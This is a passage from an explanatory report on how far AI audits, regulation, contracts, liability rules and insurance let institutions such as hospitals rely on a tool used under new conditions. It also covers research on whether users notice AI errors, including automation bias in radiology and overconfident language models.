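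A hospital in Paris that buys a hiring tool covered by the Act may therefore have no third-party audit to rely on. The provider's own assessment is still more than a sales claim, because the provider must document it and the authorities can ask to see the documents. A substantial modification also requires a new assessment, unless the system keeps learning in use and the provider planned the change from the start. This exception resembles the change control plans for medical devices in the US. The Commission can later require outside assessment for hiring and the other listed uses if self-assessment proves ineffective.

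### What deployers must do

The Act makes the deployer responsible for managing many of the differences between the conditions of assessment and those of use. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

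The duty on input data comes closest to a rule about distribution shift, but it would not help the recruiter much. A hospital controls the job descriptions and scoring criteria it enters, but not the accents of the people who apply. The hospital also needs to know which people the provider intended the system for. The Act requires the instructions to state a system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The hospital could reweight transcription error rates for its own applicants if the instructions gave them by accent, but not if they gave only a single overall figure.

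The duty to monitor has a similar weakness, since deployers monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". A hospital will probably compare a sample of transcripts with the recordings if the provider recommends it, but if the provider never thought of accents, the hospital could follow every instruction and still miss the problem. Suspending the tool depends on someone having a reason to worry about it.

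### When the deployer becomes the provider

Some deployers change what a system is for. Suppose a company buys a general-purpose chatbot to draft emails, which isn't a high-risk use, and its personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants, which is. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in place of the chatbot's maker. The company then has to assess the chatbot for this purpose and write the technical documentation.

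This seems fair, because the company chose the new use and the maker never tested for it. But the company would struggle to do the assessment alone, since it knows little about how the maker built or tested the model. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute's annotated version, 2026), an amendment passed in July 2026, therefore requires the original provider to hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. An institution that wants to judge whether an earlier result applies to its own conditions would need much the same information and access.

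But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A cautious chatbot maker will presumably say so in its terms. The company would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under this provision to the evidence it needs to fulfil them. The exception is defensible, since a maker that has forbidden a use should not have to support it, and a company that can't get the evidence perhaps shouldn't rank applicants with a chatbot. But a busy personnel department may do so anyway, without realising that it has become a provider.

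The Act is less clear about a change from one high-risk purpose to another. Suppose an employer buys AI Interviewer to screen applicants and later uses it to decide promotions, which is also a high-risk use. The provision on changed purposes covers only systems that were not high-risk before. The employer would become the provider if it had made a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as an unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If the employer left the software alone and just used it to interview its own staff, it is debatable whether it changed the system. If the instructions limit the tool to hiring, the employer would still be breaching its duty to follow them, but that breach does not oblige anyone to carry out the assessment that the new use needs.

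None of these duties on deployers applies yet. The July 2026 amendment delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the annex, including hiring, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a European hospital that wants to know whether a hiring tool suits its applicants has to rely on other laws, its contract and its own tests.

### How regulators rely on one another

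When a product has already been approved in another country, a regulator faces the same choice as the hospital. Few countries can afford to review every new medicine from scratch. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) published *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* to help regulators use one another's work. The WHO defines reliance as giving significant weight to another regulator's assessment while remaining responsible for one's own decision. If a regulator instead accepts the other's decision, the WHO calls it recognition.

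A regulator that relies on another's assessment has to establish that the product is essentially the same one the first regulator assessed. It should also consider whether local conditions could change the balance of benefits and risks, for example because patients have different diseases, take other medicines or live in a hotter climate. Suppose a European regulator has approved a vaccine that keeps for two years in a refrigerator. A regulator in a hot country with frequent power cuts does not need to repeat the clinical trials, but it needs to know how long the vaccine lasts at 35°C.

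This is much like Steel's solution to the extrapolator's circle, because the second regulator concentrates on the points where an important difference is likely. Local Law 144 has nothing comparable. An employer that relies on a pooled audit need not say how its applicants differ from the others in the pool, or show that it uses the same version of the tool.

The WHO also evaluates regulators and publishes a list of those that meet its standards, so a small country doesn't have to judge for itself whose work is sound, but New York's department keeps no list of approved auditors.

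### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on each other's audits more than most institutions do. The country where a manufacturer builds an aircraft certifies the design, and other countries usually accept the certificate after a limited review of their own. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed the same month. The FAA had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees, so foreign authorities that relied on the FAA were also relying on Boeing.

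The aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which did not use AI. It pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail and extended it to lower speeds, but some people at the FAA who needed to know about these changes did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds. In audit terms, the version had changed and the assumption about users was wrong.

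On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. Authorities around the world went on relying on the aircraft's certificate for more than four months. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and EASA on 12 March, while the FAA still held that it had no basis to do so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March.

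EASA then declined to rely on the FAA for the repair. It insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself, reviewed parts of the flight controls beyond MCAS and flew its own tests. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, and EASA did so ten weeks later with some conditions of its own, such as allowing pilots to switch off a false stall warning that might distract them. China's airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

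The case is partly reassuring because it shows that reliance can end quickly. Under their agreements, authorities had kept the power to ground an aircraft that another authority considered safe, and they used it within days of the second crash. But the first crash had already given them a reason to examine MCAS more closely, and the fact that so many countries had accepted the certificate added little evidence about MCAS.

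EASA could also replace the FAA's review with its own because it employs engineers and test pilots. A small country's regulator could ground the aircraft but could not have checked the repair. Most hospitals are in a similar position with a hiring tool. They can stop using it in an afternoon but would struggle to establish whether the next version is better. The tool's failures are also harder to notice than two crashes, because denying a qualified nurse an interview leaves no obvious evidence of a mistake.

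### Is permission to rely a reason to trust?

By Jacovi and Miller's test, permission to use a tool is a reason to trust it only if a worse tool would be less likely to get permission. Permission under Local Law 144 largely fails this test. If a new version of AI Interviewer rejected twice as many Asian nurses, the employer would have to publish different ratios but could keep using the tool under that law. The employer's right to use the tool is therefore almost no evidence of fairness, though the published ratios provide some.

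As written, the EU's rules do somewhat better, because a provider that finds its system doesn't meet the requirements may not sell it, and a deployer that notices a serious risk must stop using it. Both safeguards rely on people who would lose money or time by using them. The grounding of the 737 MAX passes the test most clearly, but it came only after 346 people had died.

Simion and Willard-Kyle's default would let a recruiter presume that her vendor and auditor have obeyed Local Law 144, but only if people generally obey it. The Comptroller found that the department rarely enforced the law and missed most of the potential problems in what it reviewed, which is a reason to doubt that people generally obey it. Even a vendor that fully obeys the law could supply the pooled audit in the table.

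When the law lets an employer rely on an audit of other conditions, the employer knows what it must do to avoid a fine, and a small firm can use a tool that it could never afford to audit alone. A rule that accepted only audits of identical conditions would stop nearly every employer from relying on a shared audit, since no two employers have the same applicants. Lawmakers need a rule that thousands of institutions can follow, so they can reasonably accept that some audits will be a poor match for how a tool is used, but each institution still has to find out whether the audit matches its own use.

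Connecticut's approach may give employers a better reason to test tools on their own data. From October 2027, the state will require employers to tell candidates about automated tools but will not require audits. According to Cunningham and Witt, courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge discrimination claims. An employer that offers a pooled audit in its defence can expect the other side to ask for the employer's own figures. But this happens only after someone sues, and an applicant who never learns why the tool rejected her is unlikely to sue.

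A hospital in New York could follow the WHO's approach without a change in the law. The hospital would read the audit, confirm that it uses the same version of the tool, list how its own applicants differ, and test those differences. If the auditor's pool already includes the hospital's records, the hospital would first ask for its own row of the table.

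## What do contracts, liability and insurance add to an audit?

A hospital can ask an auditor for its own row of a pooled table, but it can insist only if a contract gives it the right. A right to inspect recordings and transcripts also gives the hospital evidence about the tool. A contract can make the provider pay if the tool fails. For example, a warranty that promises payment if the tool falls below some standard gives the provider a reason to make it work. If the provider can't pay, an insurer may. Insurance and caps on damages move the loss from one party to another, but that by itself doesn't show how likely the loss is.

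### When a promise is evidence

A warranty can be indirect evidence of a system's quality if a provider with a worse system would refuse to offer the same warranty. Suppose a provider charges €20,000 a year for interview software and promises to pay €500,000 if the software garbles more than 5% of interviews with accented candidates. A provider whose software has a 1% chance of failing that standard expects to pay €5,000 and can afford the promise. A provider whose software has a 50% chance of failing expects to pay €250,000 and would have good reason to refuse.

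The promise loses most of its value if the contract caps damages at one year's fees. The weaker provider then expects to pay €10,000, which is less than it earns, so it signs too. It also signs without a cap if the hospital has only a 5% chance of detecting and proving the failure, because it then expects to pay only €12,500. A warranty about accents is therefore worth little to a hospital that has no right to compare recordings with transcripts.

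### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template for public bodies, such as state hospitals. Buyers don't have to use them, as Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* points out.

The most useful feature of the model clauses may be their definition of intended purpose. The AI Act defines it as the use the provider intends, whereas the clauses define it as the use the buyer intends, including its context and conditions. A hospital could therefore write "screening interviews with nurses, many of whom trained abroad" into the contract. The supplier would then have to develop the system with data that suit this setting and, if the hospital asked, test it in the hospital's own environment. The supplier would also have to assess the risks of reasonably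 foreseeable misuse.

Several clauses give the buyer information after delivery. The system must keep logs, and an optional clause gives the buyer access to them in real time. After a "substantial modification", the supplier must update its documentation and assess the system again. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year, or after any such modification, and may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for its own auditor and owes the supplier a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier has broken its obligations.

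The clauses define a substantial modification much as the AI Act does. The supplier will usually be the first to judge whether a change qualifies, and it could decide that new transcription software doesn't. A hospital would be safer with a simpler clause requiring the supplier to give 30 days' notice of any change to the models and keep the old version running for comparison. Neither kind of clause would alert the hospital to a change in who applies.

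The clauses provide weaker financial protection. A supplier that fails to fix a fault found in an audit is in default, but the indemnities cover only claims over intellectual property, data protection and "equivalent rights". If a rejected nurse sued the hospital for discrimination, the hospital would probably have to seek compensation under other parts of the contract. If it used the tool for promotions without adding them to the stated purpose, it would have to argue that this was foreseeable misuse.

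A hospital buying an agent to answer billing questions would probably use the lighter EU model contract for AI systems that are not high-risk. According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, that version lacks both a conformity assessment before delivery and the detailed audit provisions.

### A large provider's standard terms

Few buyers can negotiate terms like these with the largest AI companies. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms are fairly typical of what a business accepts when it signs up online. Anthropic supplied its models "as is" and made each customer responsible for judging whether the outputs suited the customer's use, including whether a person should review them. It limited its liability for most claims to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

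Anthropic promised to defend paying customers against claims that their use of the service infringed intellectual property. The promise excluded claims that arose from a customer combining the service with other companies' technology, which is how most businesses build agents.

These terms could not exclude use outside a stated purpose, because a general-purpose model has none. A separate usage policy prohibited some uses and set extra conditions for others, and the customer bore most of the risk of all other uses. By the reasoning above, a company's willingness to sign such terms is hardly evidence that its model can reschedule appointments, because the company would lose at most a year's fees if the model couldn't.

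Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Customers could also choose a dated version instead of automatically receiving the latest one. A hospital could use those 60 days to run old requests through the replacement model.

### Can an outsider sue the auditor?

If the provider won't pay, a buyer might try to sue the auditor. Courts have mostly worked out the rules in cases about accountants.

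In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth about $1 million. Stern was insolvent. The accountants had supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders and others, but they had never heard of Ultramares, a company that lent Stern money after seeing one. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that Ultramares could not recover its losses from the accountants for carelessness alone. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed a new trial on fraud, because an accountant who certifies something without genuinely believing it may have deceived everyone who relied on it.

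Britain's House of Lords ruled similarly in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity and then taken it over, relying on audited accounts that reported a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that Fidelity had lost more than £400,000. The Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, because the law requires company audits so that shareholders as a body can supervise the directors, not so that investors can decide what to buy. An auditor does owe an outsider a duty if it knows that the outsider, or an identifiable class that includes the outsider, will receive its report for a particular kind of transaction and will probably rely on it.

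Many US states follow a somewhat broader rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a summary of American law written by judges, lawyers and scholars. An auditor can be liable to a limited group of people if it intends to guide them, or knows its client does, even if it can't name them. The loss must come from the transaction the auditor had in mind or a substantially similar one. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, an accountant agrees to audit a company solely for a loan from one bank. That bank fails, and the company shows the audit to a second bank, which lends the same amount and loses money. The accountant is not liable for the second bank's loss.

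The table shows how these rules apply to a hospital that buys an audited hiring tool. In this example, the auditor knew that the provider would pass the report to customers.

| Rule | Who can sue over a careless audit | Hospital using the tool for screening | Hospital using it for promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares* | The client, and others whose relationship with the auditor is close to a contract | Probably not, unless it dealt with the auditor | No |
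| *Caparo* | A known person or class, for a known kind of transaction | Possibly | Probably not |
| *Restatement* | A limited group, for the intended transaction or one much like it | Quite possibly | Only if a court found the two uses substantially similar |

Even a hospital in the right group would have to show that the auditor had been careless and that the report was wrong. The recruiter's hospital could not show this about accents, because BABL AI acknowledged that gap in its report. An auditor that accurately describes a narrow scope faces little risk of liability to people who use the system outside that scope. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore make an auditor more careful about what it examines, but it could also encourage the auditor to examine less and add more disclaimers.

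Courts are more willing to help people who suffer physical injury than people who lose money. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), England's Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed, although the two had no dealings with each other.

### The breast implant auditor

The longest test of an auditor's duty to people who never saw its report concerns TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. From 1997 to 2010 it was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. It assessed PIP's quality system and design documents, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants and sell them across the EU. PIP filled many of them with industrial silicone not approved for use in the body. TÜV announced its inspections in advance, so PIP switched to the approved gel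 before each visit and hid the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP became insolvent.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. A German appeal court rejected her claim, partly because protecting people outside the contract would have extended TÜV's liability indefinitely, according to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*. Cardozo had had the same worry. The case then went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the court found that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations if there were signs that a device might not comply. It also found that notified bodies exist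 to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost later that year because the German courts had found no breach of duty.

A German health insurer then sued TÜV for about €50,000, the cost of further operations on 26 women. In *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) held that the women had no rights under the contract between PIP and TÜV. PIP had hired TÜV to get its product onto the market, and nothing suggested that the women had chosen the implants because of TÜV's work, which they couldn't see. But the court held that TÜV could be liable in tort, which doesn't require a contract, because the rules on notified bodies protect individual patients. It also noted that if only the client can sue, an auditor risks a claim for being too strict but not for being too lax. The court sent the case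 back to Nuremberg to establish whether TÜV had breached its duties.

French courts went further. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that in February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women. The Cour d'appel (2021) reasoned that a check would have revealed an obvious mismatch between the approved gel PIP bought and the implants it made, that TÜV would then have had to investigate further, and that surprise visits would have exposed the fraud. In May 2021, a Paris court also ruled for the women in a case brought by 2,700 of them. Euronews (2021) reports that a defence lawyer had called TÜV a scapegoat, targeted because it was solvent.

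Accounts differ on what France's highest civil court decided on 25 May 2023. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the court had confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stressed that the court had overturned part or all of the appeal judgments and sent the dispute to Lyon, and that criminal courts had found TÜV to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

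The rulings explain much of the difference. In *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023), the Cour de cassation treated the gel volumes as a warning sign that could justify a surprise visit. The volumes were too low for PIP's output, and were zero in 2004. But in *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023), the same court faulted an appeal court for blaming TÜV for implants marked since April 2001, even though the fraud had begun only in late 2002 and TÜV should have spotted the mismatch in November 2004. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 that a certifier could be liable for failing to make surprise visits.

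TÜV got into legal trouble in France over evidence its auditors already had access to. An AI auditor might be in a similar position if a provider's files showed that half of all candidates with accents had scored zero and the auditor never asked why. But the German ruling depended on the legal role of notified bodies. Providers of hiring tools assess themselves under the AI Act, so a nurse rejected by such a tool in Berlin would have no notified body to sue.

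### The new Product Liability Directive

Patients can also claim against the maker of a product. EU countries must apply new rules on these claims from 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The rules cover products placed on the market after that date, and older law governs the rest. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025, so Law360 expects the directive to be the main EU standard for some time.

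A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking into account its "reasonably foreseeable use". This covers the use the maker describes, the ordinary use that the design suggests, and other lawful uses that are easy to predict. It also covers some misuse, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.

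Liability can therefore reach further than an audit. In the earlier example, a hospital connected a billing agent to its clinic calendar, and the agent postponed a test by three weeks for a patient on blood thinners. If the patient had a stroke, the provider could not escape liability just by showing that it had sold and tested the agent for billing. A court would ask whether rescheduling was foreseeable, which would be easy to argue if the provider had advertised the calendar connection. The patient would still have to show that a defect in the agent caused the stroke, but a court could order the provider to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the provider refused. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the patient would need to show only that a defect was likely.

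The directive also covers changes made after sale. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose later, but not if the cause was its own software update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the maker's liability. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also adds or increases a hazard.

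Connecting the agent to the calendar might meet that test, which would make the hospital liable as a manufacturer. Much would depend on whether the provider had consented to the connection, and making it technically possible doesn't count as consent. It is also unclear whether a hospital that uses the altered agent only on its own patients has "put it into service", and no court has yet had the chance to decide.

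Staying within the stated purpose may also help a hospital recover compensation it has had to pay. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a French ruling from February 2026 that a professional held liable without fault can get full reimbursement from the producer if it was not at fault in how it used the product.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a nurse wrongly rejected by a hiring tool can't claim under it. It also doesn't list auditors among the parties who must pay. A provider can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured patient, but it can limit what it owes the hospital.

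### What insurers exclude

A right to compensation is worth little against a company with no money, and insurance is supposed to solve that problem. PIP had a policy with the insurer Allianz, but it covered only harm in French territory. According to Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*, the EU's highest court found no unlawful discrimination in this limit. Allianz also tried to void the policy because PIP had lied about its gel. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reports that a court ordered Allianz to compensate 29 women but capped its cover at €3 million. By comparison, the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 13,000 women, a total of €39 million.

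Similarly, if a hospital told its insurer that the agent answered billing questions and then let the agent reschedule appointments, the insurer might refuse to pay.

Many ordinary business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, but insurers have begun to write exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, covering any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier AI companies that sell to the state to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

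Insurers rely on most customers having no claim in a given year, but if 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, one bad update could produce 10,000 claims in a week. An insurer might refuse to cover that risk even if the chance of a bad update were tiny, so an AI exclusion doesn't show that the insurer considers AI unusually dangerous.

### Do premiums carry information about risk?

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI and check the system first. AIUC, for example, ties its insurance to the AIUC-1 certificate. In 2025 the startup Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that could pay if a system's performance dropped, such as a chatbot going from 95% correct answers to 85%. Someone then has to measure performance both before and after the sale, which gives the buyer new evidence. But such a policy covers only deterioration, so the hospital would have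 no claim if its interview software had always misheard Filipino nurses.

In principle, an insurance premium reflects the insurer's estimate of risk, and the insurer loses money if that estimate is too low. If an insurer charges €20,000 a year for €1 million of cover, and half the premium goes to its costs and profit, it expects to pay out €10,000 a year, equivalent to one total loss every 100 years. A buyer could compare this premium with the premium for a rival product.

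In practice, an insurance premium is probably only a rough measure of an AI system's risk. Insurers have few past AI claims to learn from, and they may set prices by a customer's industry and revenue without testing its software. By Jacovi and Miller's standard, a low premium justifies trust only if a worse system would have cost more to insure. The premium also reflects only losses that lead to claims under the policy, so a hiring tool that rejects good nurses without anyone noticing could be very cheap to insure. Insurance can also reduce a hospital's incentive to test a system, because the hospital has less to lose from a failure, though a large deductible would restore some of that incentive.

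Insurers have produced good evidence about risk when they inspected the customer's own equipment. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 after a series of deadly explosions, sent inspectors to the boilers it insured. An insurer could do the equivalent for an AI agent by replaying 200 of a hospital's rescheduling requests before quoting a price. Until insurers do this routinely, the hospital could ask for two quotes, one for billing alone and one that includes rescheduling, and ask what evidence supports the difference. If both prices were the same, the insurer probably did not assess how the agent handles rescheduling.

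## Can individual users notice that the audit no longer applies?

The test an insurer runs before quoting a price shows how an agent behaves that month. After that, daily users may be best placed to catch a change, but they see little of the system. A recruiter who uses AI Interviewer sees the job description she entered, the scores it returns and perhaps a product name. She can't compare her applicants with the auditor's test cases or other hospitals' results because she doesn't see either. The name may not help her much, since a model's behaviour can shift while its public name stays the same, as *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out.

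A user who notices a wrong answer also can't tell from it alone that conditions have changed, because audited systems make mistakes under audit conditions too. In the earlier example, transcription software garbled 2.9% of interviews in the audit and an estimated 9.2% at the recruiter's hospital. Suppose the recruiter screens 50 nurses, recognises every garbled interview and treats four or more as a sign of trouble. She would miss the change about 30% of the time, and if the rate were still 2.9%, she would raise a false alarm about 6% of the time. In practice she would recognise few of the garbled interviews, so she would miss the change much more often.

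### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Most experiments have studied the easier task of noticing a wrong answer. Radiologists should be good at this, because they can see the scan as well as the AI's suggestion. In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

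| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The figures also compare different mammograms, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same 12 without an AI suggestion.

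A newer study did make that comparison, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked slightly less intently at these images with the tool. When the tool marked something harmless, however, the readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases, compared with 21% alone.

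Practice may explain some of that improvement, since the readers always worked alone first, but it can't easily explain the missed cancers. The readers seem to have questioned the tool's marks but taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. They couldn't tell from a missing mark whether the breast was healthy or the tool had missed a cancer. The size of the effect in routine screening is uncertain, because two thirds of the test cases were cancers, a far higher share than in real screening.

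Experience helps users notice an AI's errors, though perhaps not enough. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. But each group apparently had only three readers. In Dratsch's larger study, even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

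A user's confidence is a poor guide too. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for revising their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A resident can therefore become surer of a diagnosis without finding anything new in the image.

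### Do explanations help?

An explanation could in principle reveal more than a single wrong answer does. If it shows that a model relies on the wrong information, the user has reason to doubt the model's other answers too.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians saw chest X-rays and case histories of patients with respiratory failure and rated how likely each of three possible causes was. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

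The researchers also trained some models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they may have helped a little or not at all.

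Many clinicians failed to notice that a model was using bones to diagnose a lung infection, an obvious fault that was visible in the heatmaps on their screens. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to learn the pattern. A doctor who used the same model for months might do better, or might stop looking at the heatmaps.

### Unfamiliar kinds of case

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) came closer to testing whether people notice changed conditions. The researchers trained a simple model to predict which defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, using data only from defendants aged 25 or over. Online workers then judged ten defendants from that age group and ten younger ones. The model was 68.4% accurate for the older group but only 55.0% for the younger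 group, barely better than chance. People working without the model were 60.9% accurate for the older group and 55.9% for the younger. The researchers repeated the experiment with another set of criminal records and with a task in which people guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Each task had 1,296 participants.

When the model was wrong, people agreed with it less often about younger defendants than about older ones. The same was true of the control group, who never saw the model's predictions. Much of the difference may therefore arise because people's own judgments of young defendants differ from the model's predictions, rather than because people noticed that the model was unreliable for this group. On the biographies, people were generally no better at rejecting wrong predictions about unfamiliar cases than about familiar ones.

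Some participants could change a defendant's age or criminal record and see how the prediction changed. In both crime tasks, people with this feature were more likely to find the AI's help useful, but they were no more accurate and accepted wrong predictions just as often. On unfamiliar cases, people working with the model did not significantly outperform the model alone in any of the three tasks.

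A defendant's age is easy to see, but only someone who knows that the model was trained on older people would recognize it as a warning. The software could display a message such as "this model was not trained on anyone under 25". That would work for age, which the court already records, but would be harder for accents or for features that nobody thought to list.

### When a language model sounds unsure

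Language models can express doubt in words, which could warn users that a question is outside what the model handles well. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch suggested a similar approach for medical AI, showing the probability of each output. Such warnings help only if the system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong and people then rely on it less.

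In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) instructed three models to say how sure they were of their answers to exam questions in five languages. When GPT-4o expressed near-certainty, it was wrong about 15% of the time, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The two Llama models were wrong 39% and 49% of the time when they expressed near-certainty. The models are from 2024, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

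*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a more recent study, still found overconfidence when it gave a model scenarios in which the model should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it gave a number. In this test, numerical scores were much worse than words at warning of uncertainty, even though a score may look more precise to a user than "I think".

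People also sometimes ignore a model's expressions of uncertainty. Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual participants were more likely to do so in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is so common in Japanese. Earlier research that they cite found that people rely even more on answers with no statement of confidence than on confidently worded ones, and models rarely state their confidence unless asked. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations raised 301 participants' confidence in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

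A model's stated confidence can also become unreliable when conditions change. If an auditor found that a model was right nine times in ten when it said it was "90% sure" in English, a hospital would have to test this again before relying on the model's stated confidence in Japanese.

### What radiologists do at work

In practice, users often lack the time to look for errors. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe with experience or interest in AI. Ten were not monitoring any AI, because many of their projects were still in early validation. Monitoring is probably even rarer among radiologists less interested in AI.

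The most common method was to manually compare the AI's past results with radiologists' written reports. This can miss the AI's errors if the radiologist saw its result before writing the report. In the mammography study with ten readers, a typical reader who used the tool missed about 61% of the cancers that the tool had missed. A comparison with that reader's reports would count those cases as agreement, so the missed cancers would look like correct results. A hospital could avoid this by having radiologists record their own reading of a sample of scans before they see the AI's results.

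Some departments let radiologists flag mistakes through a shared folder, a QR code or a button on the screen. One participant complained that "some will click, some won't click", and that people tend to click on errors and ignore correct results. The department then has a list of errors but can't calculate an error rate. Another said the vendor had provided no way to send feedback, and that nobody had defined what counts as an "AI adverse event". Telling staff what happened to the errors they flagged seems to help, since one radiologist had found that people stop flagging them if they hear nothing back.

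### The GPT-4o update

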